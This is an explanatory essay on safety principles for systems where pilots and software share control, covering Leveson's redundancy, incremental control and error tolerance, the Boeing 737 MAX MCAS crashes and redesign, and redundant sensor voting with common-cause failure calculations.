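# Redundancy, incremental control and error tolerance in systems where humans and software share control

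## What shared control is and what the three principles require

Shared control means that a person and an automated system both influence the same process, at once, in turn, or with one supervising the other. In an airliner, the standard example, software moves the control surfaces for most of the flight while the pilots choose the altitude and heading, and the pilots can take over by hand. Cars that steer to stay in their lane and some medical devices share control in a similar way. A person and a computer have different weaknesses, so each may catch mistakes the other misses, but either can be wrong, and their actions can conflict.

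Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in systems that contain software, describes design principles for such systems in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Three of them give a controller, human or machine, a chance to recover when something has gone wrong. Redundancy provides more than one way to reach a safe state. Incremental control breaks a critical action into steps. Error tolerance lets people notice errors and reverse them in time.

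### Three forms of shared control

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) sorts existing designs by how the human and the automation divide the work. In traded control, one party flies at a time, then hands over to the other. For example, an autopilot disconnects when it can no longer handle the situation, and the pilot has to fly by hand. Eraslan and colleagues see this common design as weak because the autopilot disconnects when the aircraft is already in trouble, which may be the worst moment for a pilot to take over.

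In supervisory control, the automation flies the aircraft while the pilot sets its targets. For example, the pilot selects 10,000 feet, and the autopilot moves the elevator as needed to reach and hold that altitude.

In combined control, both parties act on the same time scale. Researchers have built control sticks that the software also pushes on. A drone operator, for example, feels a force steering away from an obstacle and can overpower it by pushing harder. The two parties don't need to share a stick. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) nose-down without a pilot command, acted while the pilots were flying by hand.

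Two systems with the same form of shared control can resolve disagreements between the human and the software differently, depending on authority and arbitration. A party's authority is how much of the available control action it can command and whether the other party can override it. Arbitration is the rule that decides how the human and automated commands combine or which one prevails. With the force-feedback stick, for example, the rule is that the stronger push prevails.

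Eraslan and colleagues tested a traded and a supervisory design in a flight simulator, with sudden damage to the aircraft's controls. Both designs gave the pilot a reading of how much control the aircraft had in reserve. If an actuator (the device that moves a control surface) is at position u and its limit is u_max, the share left is

c = 1 − |u| / u_max

so a surface at 15 degrees out of a possible 20 has a quarter of its travel left. In the traded design, the pilot used this reading to decide when to take over. In the supervisory design, the autopilot kept flying and the pilot gave it two numbers: an estimate of how effective the damaged controls still were, and a setting for how far to relax the aircraft's performance goals. These designs kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left more control in reserve. The participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours and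 several university students whom the researchers had trained, so the result is an early one. Still, it suggests that a handover goes better when the pilot can see the trouble coming.

### The control loop

All three forms use the same control loop. A controller issues a control action, an actuator carries it out, the process changes, and sensors send feedback to the controller. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls, and chooses its next action based on that model. A pilot's process model is a set of beliefs, while an autopilot's is a set of stored values and rules. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, says a process model must contain the relationships between the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state.

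When an autopilot holding 10,000 feet gets an altimeter reading of 9,800, it raises the nose, the aircraft climbs, and the next reading shows the result. If the altimeter reads 200 feet low and the aircraft is already at 10,000 feet, the autopilot makes the same correction, wrongly. In Leveson's account, many accidents happen in this way. The controller's model of the process doesn't match the process itself, so the controller gives a bad command or fails to give a necessary one. The model can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong later because feedback is missing or false, or because nobody allowed for a delay.

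A pilot who supervises an autopilot needs one mental model of the aircraft and another of the autopilot. The second is often harder to keep up to date. Leveson lists "What did it just do?" and "What will it do next?" among the questions typical of pilots who have lost track of the automation. A pilot can know the altitude, speed and heading and still be unable to answer either question.

### What the three principles ask for

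Redundancy means having a second way to obtain a reading, carry out a function or reach a safe state, though engineers often use the word for spare parts, such as a second pump or several computers that vote. Leveson's principle is that there should be several ways to get from an unsafe state to a safe one, and only one way to get from a safe state to an unsafe one. The book's sentence mistakenly describes going from unsafe to safe in both halves, but her course slides, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), make the meaning clear with the general rule that hazardous states should be hard to get into and safe states easy. A pilot who can stop an autopilot with a button on the control wheel, with a switch on the panel or by cutting its power has three ways out.

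Adding safety equipment can cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe how a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. It stopped the flow of coolant to the core, and part of the core melted. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, well behind removing the hazard or simplifying the design. They object mainly to the added complexity, so their criticism applies less to a fallback that uses equipment the system already has.

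Incremental control means carrying out a critical action in steps, with feedback after each step and the option to stop or compensate. Leveson's example is arming, aiming and then firing a weapon. The pauses let the controller check the assumptions behind the decision while it can still change course. Without feedback between them, the separate steps would only slow the operator down. The controller also needs compensating actions, which modify or abort an earlier step before it does significant damage.

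Steps get more complicated when a person commands a computer and the computer runs the process. If the computer can't complete a step within a set time, the person may carry on as if the step were complete. Leveson recommends either telling the operator about the delay or cancelling the whole sequence and reporting the cancellation. She also warns that too many minor messages can endanger a pilot at a busy moment, so designers have to decide which messages justify an interruption.

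The principle of error tolerance comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error and safety. People make errors all the time, he observed, and usually catch them before any harm follows, but a badly designed system can rob them of the chance. In an error-tolerant system, errors are observable within a suitable time limit, and they are reversible before the consequences become unacceptable. As a rough formula:

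time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

Designers can work on any of the three terms. Repeating an operator's input on a screen shortens the time to notice an error, and an undo command shortens the time to correct it. Ample spacing between aircraft lengthens the time until harm. Dulac and colleagues point out that it lets air traffic controllers correct their mistakes before anyone is in danger. Leveson also applies Rasmussen's definition to computer errors, so that they too should be observable and reversible, whether the human or the computer reverses them.

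A bathtub shows how the three principles differ. It has redundancy because the tap, the plug and the overflow drain near the rim each provide a way to keep water off the floor. Control is incremental when the bather runs the tap for a while, checks the level and then runs it again. The tub tolerates error if a bather who forgets the tap can notice and shut it off before the water reaches the rim.

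Suppose a bath has room for 40 liters above the level the bather wants, the tap delivers 10 liters a minute, and the overflow drain is blocked. The bath will overflow four minutes after the water passes that level. Someone who checks every three minutes will be in time to prevent this, but someone who checks every ten may not be. If the water runs twice as fast, twice as much enters in the same time and the bath overflows in two minutes, so even the first person may come too late to pull the plug.

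Feedback matters just as much, because a bather who can't see or hear the water gains nothing from filling the tub in steps and has no reason to reach for the tap or the plug. A working overflow drain would still help, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. But it often empties into the same waste pipe as the plughole, so a clog there can disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail together for the same reason.

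### Slips, mistakes and things left undone

How easily someone notices an error depends on the kind of error. An operator who means to press button A but presses B has made a slip, because the intention was right but the execution was wrong. An operator who presses A as intended, when A is the wrong button for the situation, has made a mistake. Johnson (2001) adds the lapse, an invisible failure of execution such as forgetting a name.

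Slips are easier to design against than mistakes. Controls that look different and sit far apart make slips rarer, and a display that shows "B" to an operator who meant to choose A exposes the slip at once. The display does not help with a mistake, because it shows what the operator meant to do. A request to confirm helps little, because an operator who believes that A is right will confirm it. Feedback from the process itself can expose a mistake, but it often arrives later and is harder to read.

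Rasmussen saw many human errors as experiments that failed where nobody could correct them in time. One reason to keep people in control is that they can try something new when no procedure applies. A designer who tried to eliminate all mistakes would eliminate that ability too, so a more realistic aim is to make the experiments safer.

Pilots can err by taking a wrong action, called an error of commission, or by failing to take a necessary one, called an error of omission. In older, simpler cockpits most pilot errors were errors of commission. Pilots find most of these quickly, because a pilot who has just moved a lever tends to look for the effect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots working with cockpit automation, describe a shift toward errors of omission in more automated aircraft. The automation may have changed something that no pilot asked for. Pilots don't expect the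 change, so they don't check for it, especially when the workload is high.

This makes Rasmussen's definition harder to meet for computer errors than for human ones. A display may show the error and still not meet the definition if the pilot has no reason to look at it.

### Why a reliable component can still be unsafe

Better components would not make these principles unnecessary. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its required function, in the specified manner, over a given time and under specified conditions. Reliability therefore depends on the specification, and a perfectly reliable component will do something dangerous every time if its specification calls for it.

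Her example is a chemical reactor under computer control. Cooling water must be flowing into a condenser whenever the computer adds catalyst, so the software has to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. If the requirements leave out that order, the software can meet every one of them and still open the catalyst valve first. The reactor is then in a hazardous state even though both valves and the computer work.

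Thomas (2016), another safety engineer, describes a case of this kind from the battery fires on the Boeing 787. One module monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts that would blow it overboard. A separate power unit monitored the battery voltage and, when it was low, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. Each function was sensible on its own, but in a battery fire the voltage dropped, the ventilation shut down, and the smoke could no longer leave the aircraft. The fault was in the requirements, which all the software met.

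An unreliable system can also be safe. A railway signal with a weak cable is unreliable, but if its arm falls to "stop" whenever the cable breaks, the failure delays trains without wrecking them.

Counting failures is therefore not enough in shared control. A second computer protects against the first one breaking, but if both follow the same flawed requirement, both will issue the same unsafe command. A human can provide a different check by asking whether the command makes sense in the situation, provided they get feedback about the situation and have time to use it.

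### Advising and acting

Decision support software shares control without operating the equipment itself. It recommends, ranks, warns or checks while a person makes the decision. In the cockpit, for example, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when one comes dangerously close. The pilot then flies the maneuver.

Thomas (2018) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe: it is missing when needed, it is wrong, its timing is off, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Leveson works through a list of this kind for TCAS and again for the pilot:

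| Problem | TCAS | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Gives no advice on a near-collision course | Does not follow the advice |
| Wrong | Gives advice that reduces vertical separation | Carries out the maneuver incorrectly |
| Late | Gives the advice too late | Responds too late |
| Too short | Withdraws the advice too soon | Stops the maneuver too soon |

When an autopilot issues a wrong command, the aircraft starts to move, and the pilot has to notice and undo the effect. Wrong advice does not change the flight path until the pilot acts on it, so there is a chance to stop the error first. However, good advice also has no effect until the pilot acts. Every row of the table therefore has two entries, either of which is enough to leave the aircraft on a collision course.

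The pilot's decision adds more protection when the pilot has feedback and time. A pilot who can see the other aircraft can check the advice against what they see. In cloud, with seconds left, the pilot can only comply or refuse, and has little basis for refusing.

Correct advice can also do harm. Two of Leveson's constraints on air traffic control advisories are that they must not call for anything the pilot or aircraft cannot carry out, and must not distract the crew from flying safely. Distraction is a risk because an adviser has to take up some of the pilot's attention to be useful, unlike an autopilot, which can act without it.

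## The Boeing 737 MAX: a system that failed on all three

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, one faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots were flying by hand. Each aircraft had a second, working sensor, but MCAS did not use it. The nose-down commands came in steps, with no limit on their total. The design also relied on the pilots to recognize and correct the error faster than they did.

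### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. These engines change how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. US rules require that the control column take a firm pull as the aircraft nears a stall, and in a few parts of the MAX's flight range the column felt too light. Boeing chose to correct this with software, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its review of the aircraft.

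MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, which turns as a whole to set the airplane's balance, or trim. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the stabilizer's rear edge. They adjust the stabilizer with electric switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, and the pilot then had to pull harder. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command took a little over nine seconds.

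According to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The company later modified it to counter a pitch-up tendency at low speed as well. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move farther for the same effect, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication was one reason the developers had not dealt with the possible consequences.

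In principle, the pilots could still override MCAS with their trim switches or shut off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches between the seats.

### One false activation

With a faulty sensor, the original design worked like this:

1. The pilots retract the flaps after takeoff with the autopilot off. The sensor reads about 20 degrees too high, so the software treats normal flight as an approach to a stall.
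2. MCAS turns the stabilizer nose-down for up to nine seconds.
3. The pilot pulls on the column to hold the nose up, then presses the trim switch. This stops MCAS and turns the stabilizer back.
4. The pilot releases the switch, and the release resets MCAS.
5. Five seconds later the sensor still reads too high, and MCAS issues another command, starting from wherever the stabilizer is now.

In a real approach to a stall, MCAS lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, the sensor registers the change, and MCAS removes its own input. If the reading stays high in level flight, the pilots can't end the event by pulling back on the column and trimming. They have to shut off the stabilizer's motor with the cutout switches, or put the aircraft in a state where MCAS doesn't operate, for instance by extending the flaps.

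Trimming back was the natural way to compensate, and pilots had to do it, but each time they released the switch, the system reset and could issue another nose-down command. According to the FAA, a press of any length was enough to cause the reset. A pilot who trimmed for one second could therefore get nine seconds of nose-down movement.

### Lion Air 610

The first accident began when mechanics in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a nearly new MAX on October 28, 2018. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT). A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

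On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew used the cutout switches and reached their destination. Afterward they reported several malfunctions but left out two important facts: they had used the cutout switches, and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, had run continuously. The aircraft flew again the next morning with the same sensor.

The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off. The pilots then got warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the flaps came up about two minutes later, automatic trim moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. On this scale, zero is fully nose-down, 4 is neutral, and a unit is about one degree. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS inactive, but they were back up less than three minutes later.

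KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS commands over the next five minutes. The captain made most of the corrections, usually within three to seven seconds, and the stabilizer readings stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for a checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic control, which kept assigning new headings. Then the captain asked him to take over the flying.

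The last minute went as follows, counting from the first MCAS command after the handover, when the stabilizer stood at 5.4 units:

| Start of command | MCAS nose-down | First officer nose-up | Last recorded position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | not given |
| 15 s | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
| 27 s | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 43 s | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

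Over these four rounds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. By the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. One more command began just before the recording stopped. All 189 people on board died.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Less than five months later, on March 10, 2019, another MAX took off from Addis Ababa with two sensors that agreed. Shortly after liftoff, the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right read about 15, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigators at BEA, cites tests by the sensor's manufacturer, which indicated that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the left sensor's vane.

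The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, and it flew for 32 seconds. The false angle also corrupted the calculation of the minimum safe speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate, and the stabilizer moved from 5.6 to 4.6 units. Four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the flaps were up and MCAS activated.

The first MCAS command ran its full nine seconds and took the stabilizer to 2.1 units. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which brought the stabilizer back only to 2.3. The next command came five seconds later. This time he trimmed for nine seconds and stopped MCAS early. The stabilizer was again at 2.3 when the crew set the switches to cutout, 38 seconds after the first command began. A third command followed, but the stabilizer did not move.

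The crew used the cutout switches, as the FAA had prescribed after the Lion Air crash. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, the easiest way to undo MCAS's trim changes. They could now trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried it and reported that it was not working. Both men kept pulling on their control columns, with an average force of 94 pounds, for about two and a half minutes. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust and the speed rose past the 340-knot limit, which increased the load on the tail.

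The crew then restored electric power to the trim and made two short nose-up inputs. About five seconds after the last of these, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. Near the end of that movement, the nose fell from half a degree above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds. The pilots pulled harder, with a peak force that EAIB gives as 110 pounds in one passage and 180 in another. The aircraft was diving at about 500 knots when the recording ended, 23 seconds after this last MCAS command began, and all 157 people on board died.

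### How the steps added up

The FAA found that all MCAS commands were incremental, each moving the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Several commands together could move the stabilizer so far out of trim that the elevator alone could not compensate.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented limit. Suppose full elevator can balance 5 degrees of nose-down stabilizer. One full command of 2.5 degrees takes up half of that. A pilot who trims back all 2.5 degrees each time can go on indefinitely, since every command starts from the same place. If the pilot trims back only half a degree each time, the imbalance after n commands is

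x = 2.5n − 0.5(n − 1)

That gives 2.5 degrees after one command, 4.5 after two and 6.5 after three. After two commands, a tenth of the elevator's balancing power remains. After three, the elevator can no longer compensate, even though no step is larger than the first, which the pilot counteracted.

Lion Air's captain was close to the stable case. He reversed nearly all of the trim MCAS applied, and after 21 commands the aircraft was still under control. His first officer reversed much less each time, and within a minute the stabilizer was almost fully nose-down. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, most of the uncorrected nose-down trim came from the first command. The captain reversed the second command almost completely, but this left the stabilizer 2.3 units lower than where MCAS had started.

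Incremental control therefore requires small steps and a pause after each one to check what it did. MCAS paused for five seconds between commands, but then used only the angle-of-attack reading, which was false. The stabilizer's position would have shown that several commands had already gone in the same direction. A limit on the stabilizer's total movement would have protected the pilots even with the false reading.

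The pilots also had too little feedback. They could feel the column getting heavier but had not been taught why. According to KNKT, neither the flight manual nor the crew training mentioned MCAS before the Lion Air accident. The display software included an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended it for every MAX, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked.

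### The three-second assumption

Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS and judged that pilots could handle it. The aviation news site AirInsight quotes the Indonesian finding that the company, following FAA guidance, assumed a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing also assumed that a pilot could control each MCAS input with the column alone and then use trim to relieve the force on it.

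In three seconds the stabilizer moves 0.8 degrees, about a third of a full command. A pilot who reacts that fast and trims back fully has a manageable problem. But both captains first trimmed after the first nose-down movement had finished, the Lion Air captain 11 seconds after it began and the Ethiopian captain 14 seconds after.

KNKT considered the delay understandable. The Lion Air crew was reacting to a growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself, and pilots who feel the nose getting heavy pull back first. The assumption is also a poor one for a failure that sets off several alarms at once. One bad sensor set off the stick shaker, produced wrong airspeed and altitude readings, and caused the nose to move down. The Lion Air captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, not the one for stopping a runaway stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that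 the FAA re-examine its standards for pilot response times, considering the effects of multiple alarms and of being startled.

The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had used the cutout switches and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the failure. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to add instructions for this case to their manuals while Boeing worked on the software. One successful crew was weak evidence, since another crew had failed to handle the same aircraft the next day. The Ethiopian Airlines crew later used the switches but still crashed.

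*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists the faulty assumptions about pilot responses among the causes of both crashes. It also faults Boeing's management and the FAA's oversight. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The staff concluded that the regulations themselves needed repair, because two compliant aircraft had crashed in under five months.

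### The 2020 redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. The FAA listed seven safety items that had to be resolved before it could fly again. Most of them correspond to one of Leveson's three principles:

| What was wrong | What changed | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A single sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors | Redundancy |
| 2. Releasing the trim switch led to repeated commands | One activation per high-angle event | Incremental control |
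| 3. Fixed steps could add up to more than the elevator could counter | A limit on total movement | Incremental control |
| 4. Crews could not manage the failure and its side effects | The software changes above, eight new or revised procedures, more training | Error tolerance |
| 5. The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | The alert works on every MAX | Error tolerance |
| 6. A rare computer fault required timely action by the pilots | The flight control computers check each other | Redundancy |
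| 7. A miscalibrated sensor got through repair and installation | An independent check after repair, and a test of both sensors before return to service | Redundancy |

The sensor comparison shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose a threshold wide enough to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. The readings differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one, so either fault would have disabled MCAS. The pilots would then have had a lighter column near a stall, a much smaller problem than a stabilizer that keeps pushing the nose down. The new MCAS shuts off when its inputs can't be trusted, just as the railway signal drops to "stop" when its cable breaks.

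If the electronics detect that one of the two sensors has failed, for instance through a broken circuit, MCAS continues to operate using the other. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could still issue only one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

Pilots can no longer trigger a new command by trimming. If they trim while MCAS is active, it pauses, and afterward it can use only what remains of the original allowance. MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack falls well below the threshold and rises again. When the angle falls, MCAS turns the stabilizer back by the amount it had added.

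The limit on total movement adds a check that the original steps lacked. The software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position at the first activation. If the difference reaches the limit, MCAS switches off while the pilots can still maneuver with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to be needed with the other changes in place, but keeps it as a further layer of protection.

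The cross-computer monitor guards against a fault that played no part in either accident. The MAX has two flight control computers, and a failed chip could make one of them send false trim commands. Each computer now calculates the correct trim command and compares it with the one the other computer sends. If the two differ for a total of one second, it blocks the other computer's commands. Both computers use the same input data for this comparison, so the monitor cannot detect a faulty sensor reading, which the 5.5-degree comparison has to catch.

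The FAA's requirement for items 4 and 6 reverses the old assumption about reaction time. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots also get better information and training. For example, the revised checklists tell them that slowing down makes the manual trim easier to use, which would have mattered to the Ethiopian crew.

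### What the investigators disagree about

No investigating agency disputes that MCAS contributed to both crashes, but they differ over how much weight to give other factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that KNKT's report lists nine contributing factors and no single cause. The factors that the accident archive BAAA reproduces include the incomplete log entry after the previous flight and the crew's trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication. KNKT adds that the crew's weaknesses had already appeared in training. For instance, the first officer's record includes a 2016 remark about difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight.

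The Ethiopian report is narrower. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces its conclusions, which identify the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The contributing factors AeroInside quotes concern the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

BEA took part in that investigation and agrees about MCAS, but objects that EAIB barely analyzed the crew's performance. In its view, the pilots should have applied the stall-recovery and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS activated. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, which the stall procedure forbids. He later trimmed too little and never reduced thrust. BEA also criticizes the airline for sending pilots the post-Lion Air information on MCAS through software that could not show whether they had understood it. The US National Transportation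 Safety Board also commented on the Ethiopian draft. EAIB left those comments out of the final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which it called an "unusual step".

The flight data support several of BEA's points. After the first command the captain trimmed for only two seconds, and the high speed made recovery harder. In simulator sessions, crews found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force was gone. But those crews were not in a real aircraft six minutes from a fatal crash, with the stick shaker active, and BEA itself thinks the physical effort of pulling probably impaired the pilots' judgment. The captain had over 8,000 flight hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total, and BEA believes the situation overwhelmed him from the start.

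The flight to Jakarta suggests that a better response might have saved either aircraft. That is a reason to improve training and maintenance, but it does not justify the original design, which relied on every crew that met the fault to respond that well. The FAA's 2020 review leaves airline maintenance and the effectiveness of pilot training to other organizations.

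## Redundant sensors and computers: voting and common failures

The redesigned MCAS switches off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because a disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one. With a third sensor, the software could reject the reading that differs from the other two and keep working. This protection depends on the sensors failing separately, which is hard to guarantee.

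### Two channels or three

Two channels are enough when a system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give the example of the Airbus A310, which controls its wing slats and flaps with two different programs on separate processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system in the Gothenburg area also uses two programs and turns the signals red when they disagree.

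Requiring two channels to agree causes more frequent shutdowns. If each channel has a 0.001 chance of failing on a flight, a single channel fails on 1,000 flights in a million. With two channels, at least one fails on about 2,000, and the system disconnects each time. But a wrong output gets through only if both channels fail on the same flight with matching errors.

An automatic landing system can't simply disconnect while landing an aircraft in thick fog. Lala (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes how the first jumbo jets dealt with this in the early 1970s. Their automatic landing systems had to work for only two or three minutes, but with no visibility. The Boeing 747 carried three analog computers. The Lockheed L-1011 had two self-checking pairs of digital computers, so if the computers in one pair disagreed, that pair could drop out and leave the landing to the other.

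The mathematician John von Neumann proposed majority voting in 1956, when he was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produced. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators think about redundancy, credits him with the insight that a system can be more reliable than its parts.

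### Choosing one reading out of three

Majority voting works well for yes-or-no answers, but healthy sensors rarely give exactly the same number. A common solution is to take the median, the middle value of three readings. If the sensors read 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.3, far from the true value. The median is 2.3, and it would still be 2.3 if the faulty sensor read 500. But if two sensors are wrong in the same direction, the median is wrong too.

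According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a 2008 accident, the Airbus A330 uses the median for most of its flight data. The flight control computers also compare each reading with the median. If one differs by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computers reject, for the rest of the flight, the part of the data unit that supplied it. Setting the threshold or the time too low would make them reject healthy sensors in ordinary flight, while setting either too high would let a faulty sensor affect the controls for longer.

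The computers can also fail, so each A330 flight control computer contains a command channel and a monitor channel. The command channel controls the actuators that move a control surface. The monitor channel separately calculates the correct position of the surface and compares it with the actual one. If the two differ by too much for too long, that computer stops controlling the surface and the next computer takes over.

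### When computers see different values

Voting gets harder when a faulty component sends different values to different computers, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. Suppose two healthy sensors read 2 and 4 degrees, and a faulty third sensor sends 1 degree to computer A and 9 degrees to computer B. A gets a median of 2 degrees and B gets a median of 4. Both computers are working correctly, but their commands differ, and a monitor may shut one of them down.

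One remedy is for the computers to exchange the values they received, so that all of them vote on the same set. This fails if one of three computers is faulty and sends different values to the other two. Each healthy computer then receives conflicting reports and can't determine which of the other two is faulty. Tolerating one such fault takes at least four computers, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty computer can't forge.

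Timing can cause a similar disagreement without a Byzantine fault. The A330's command and monitor channels sample the sensors at slightly different moments, so they can briefly use different values when a reading changes quickly.

### One failure in a billion hours

In the 1970s, NASA was studying fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers rather than cables carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The FAA first proposed that the control system should be as reliable as the wings, meaning that it should never fail, but engineers had no way to design to that requirement. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, in Communications of the ACM, the FAA set a numerical target in a one-page memo to NASA in May 1974. A failure that prevents safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", which manufacturers could show by predicting a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight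 hour.

The acceptable frequency of a failure condition depends on how bad its consequences would be. The European guidance that applied to the A330 required a catastrophic failure condition, such as one that destroys the aircraft, to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit was 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous condition, which might seriously injure or kill a small proportion of the people on board.

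A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long for any test. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing can't establish software failure rates as low as one per billion hours, and that experiments can't establish at this level that separately written programs fail independently.

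Redundancy seems to offer a way around the problem. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, engineers can measure that rate. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than required. As Downer points out, the calculation yields a reliability figure far beyond anything a laboratory could measure. But it rests on the independence of the channels, which is also the part that nobody has measured.

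The calculation also assumes that both channels were working to begin with. Suppose the second channel is an idle backup that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. A failure then goes undiscovered for 500 hours on average, so the chance that the backup is already broken at any moment is about 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 0.005. The pair now fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. Downer reports that in 1995 the FAA criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because a rarely used backup part could fail unnoticed.

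Under a separate rule, which the FAA calls fail-safe design, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments from that single failure cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. Each system had its own backup pumps and fluid, and the industry had considered the loss of all three impossible.

These calculations are poorly suited to software. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA acknowledged that nobody could determine how many errors remain in a program after testing. It therefore referred manufacturers to a software development standard that sets stricter requirements for more critical functions.

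### What shared failures do to the numbers

Consider three channels that each have a probability p = 0.001 of failing on a flight. The system works as long as two of them do. It fails if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is 3 failures per million flights, compared with 1,000 for a single channel.

Suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a flaw in their common software. The shared failures alone have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The other 95% are independent. With q = 0.00095, they add 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or about 2.7 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, more than 17 times the figure without shared failures.

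The same method gives the effect of other changes:

| Arrangement | Share of failures in common | System failures per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 1,000 |
| Three channels, two must work | None | 3 |
| Three channels, two must work | 5% | 53 |
| Five channels, three must work | 5% | 50 |
| Three channels, two must work | 1% | 13 |

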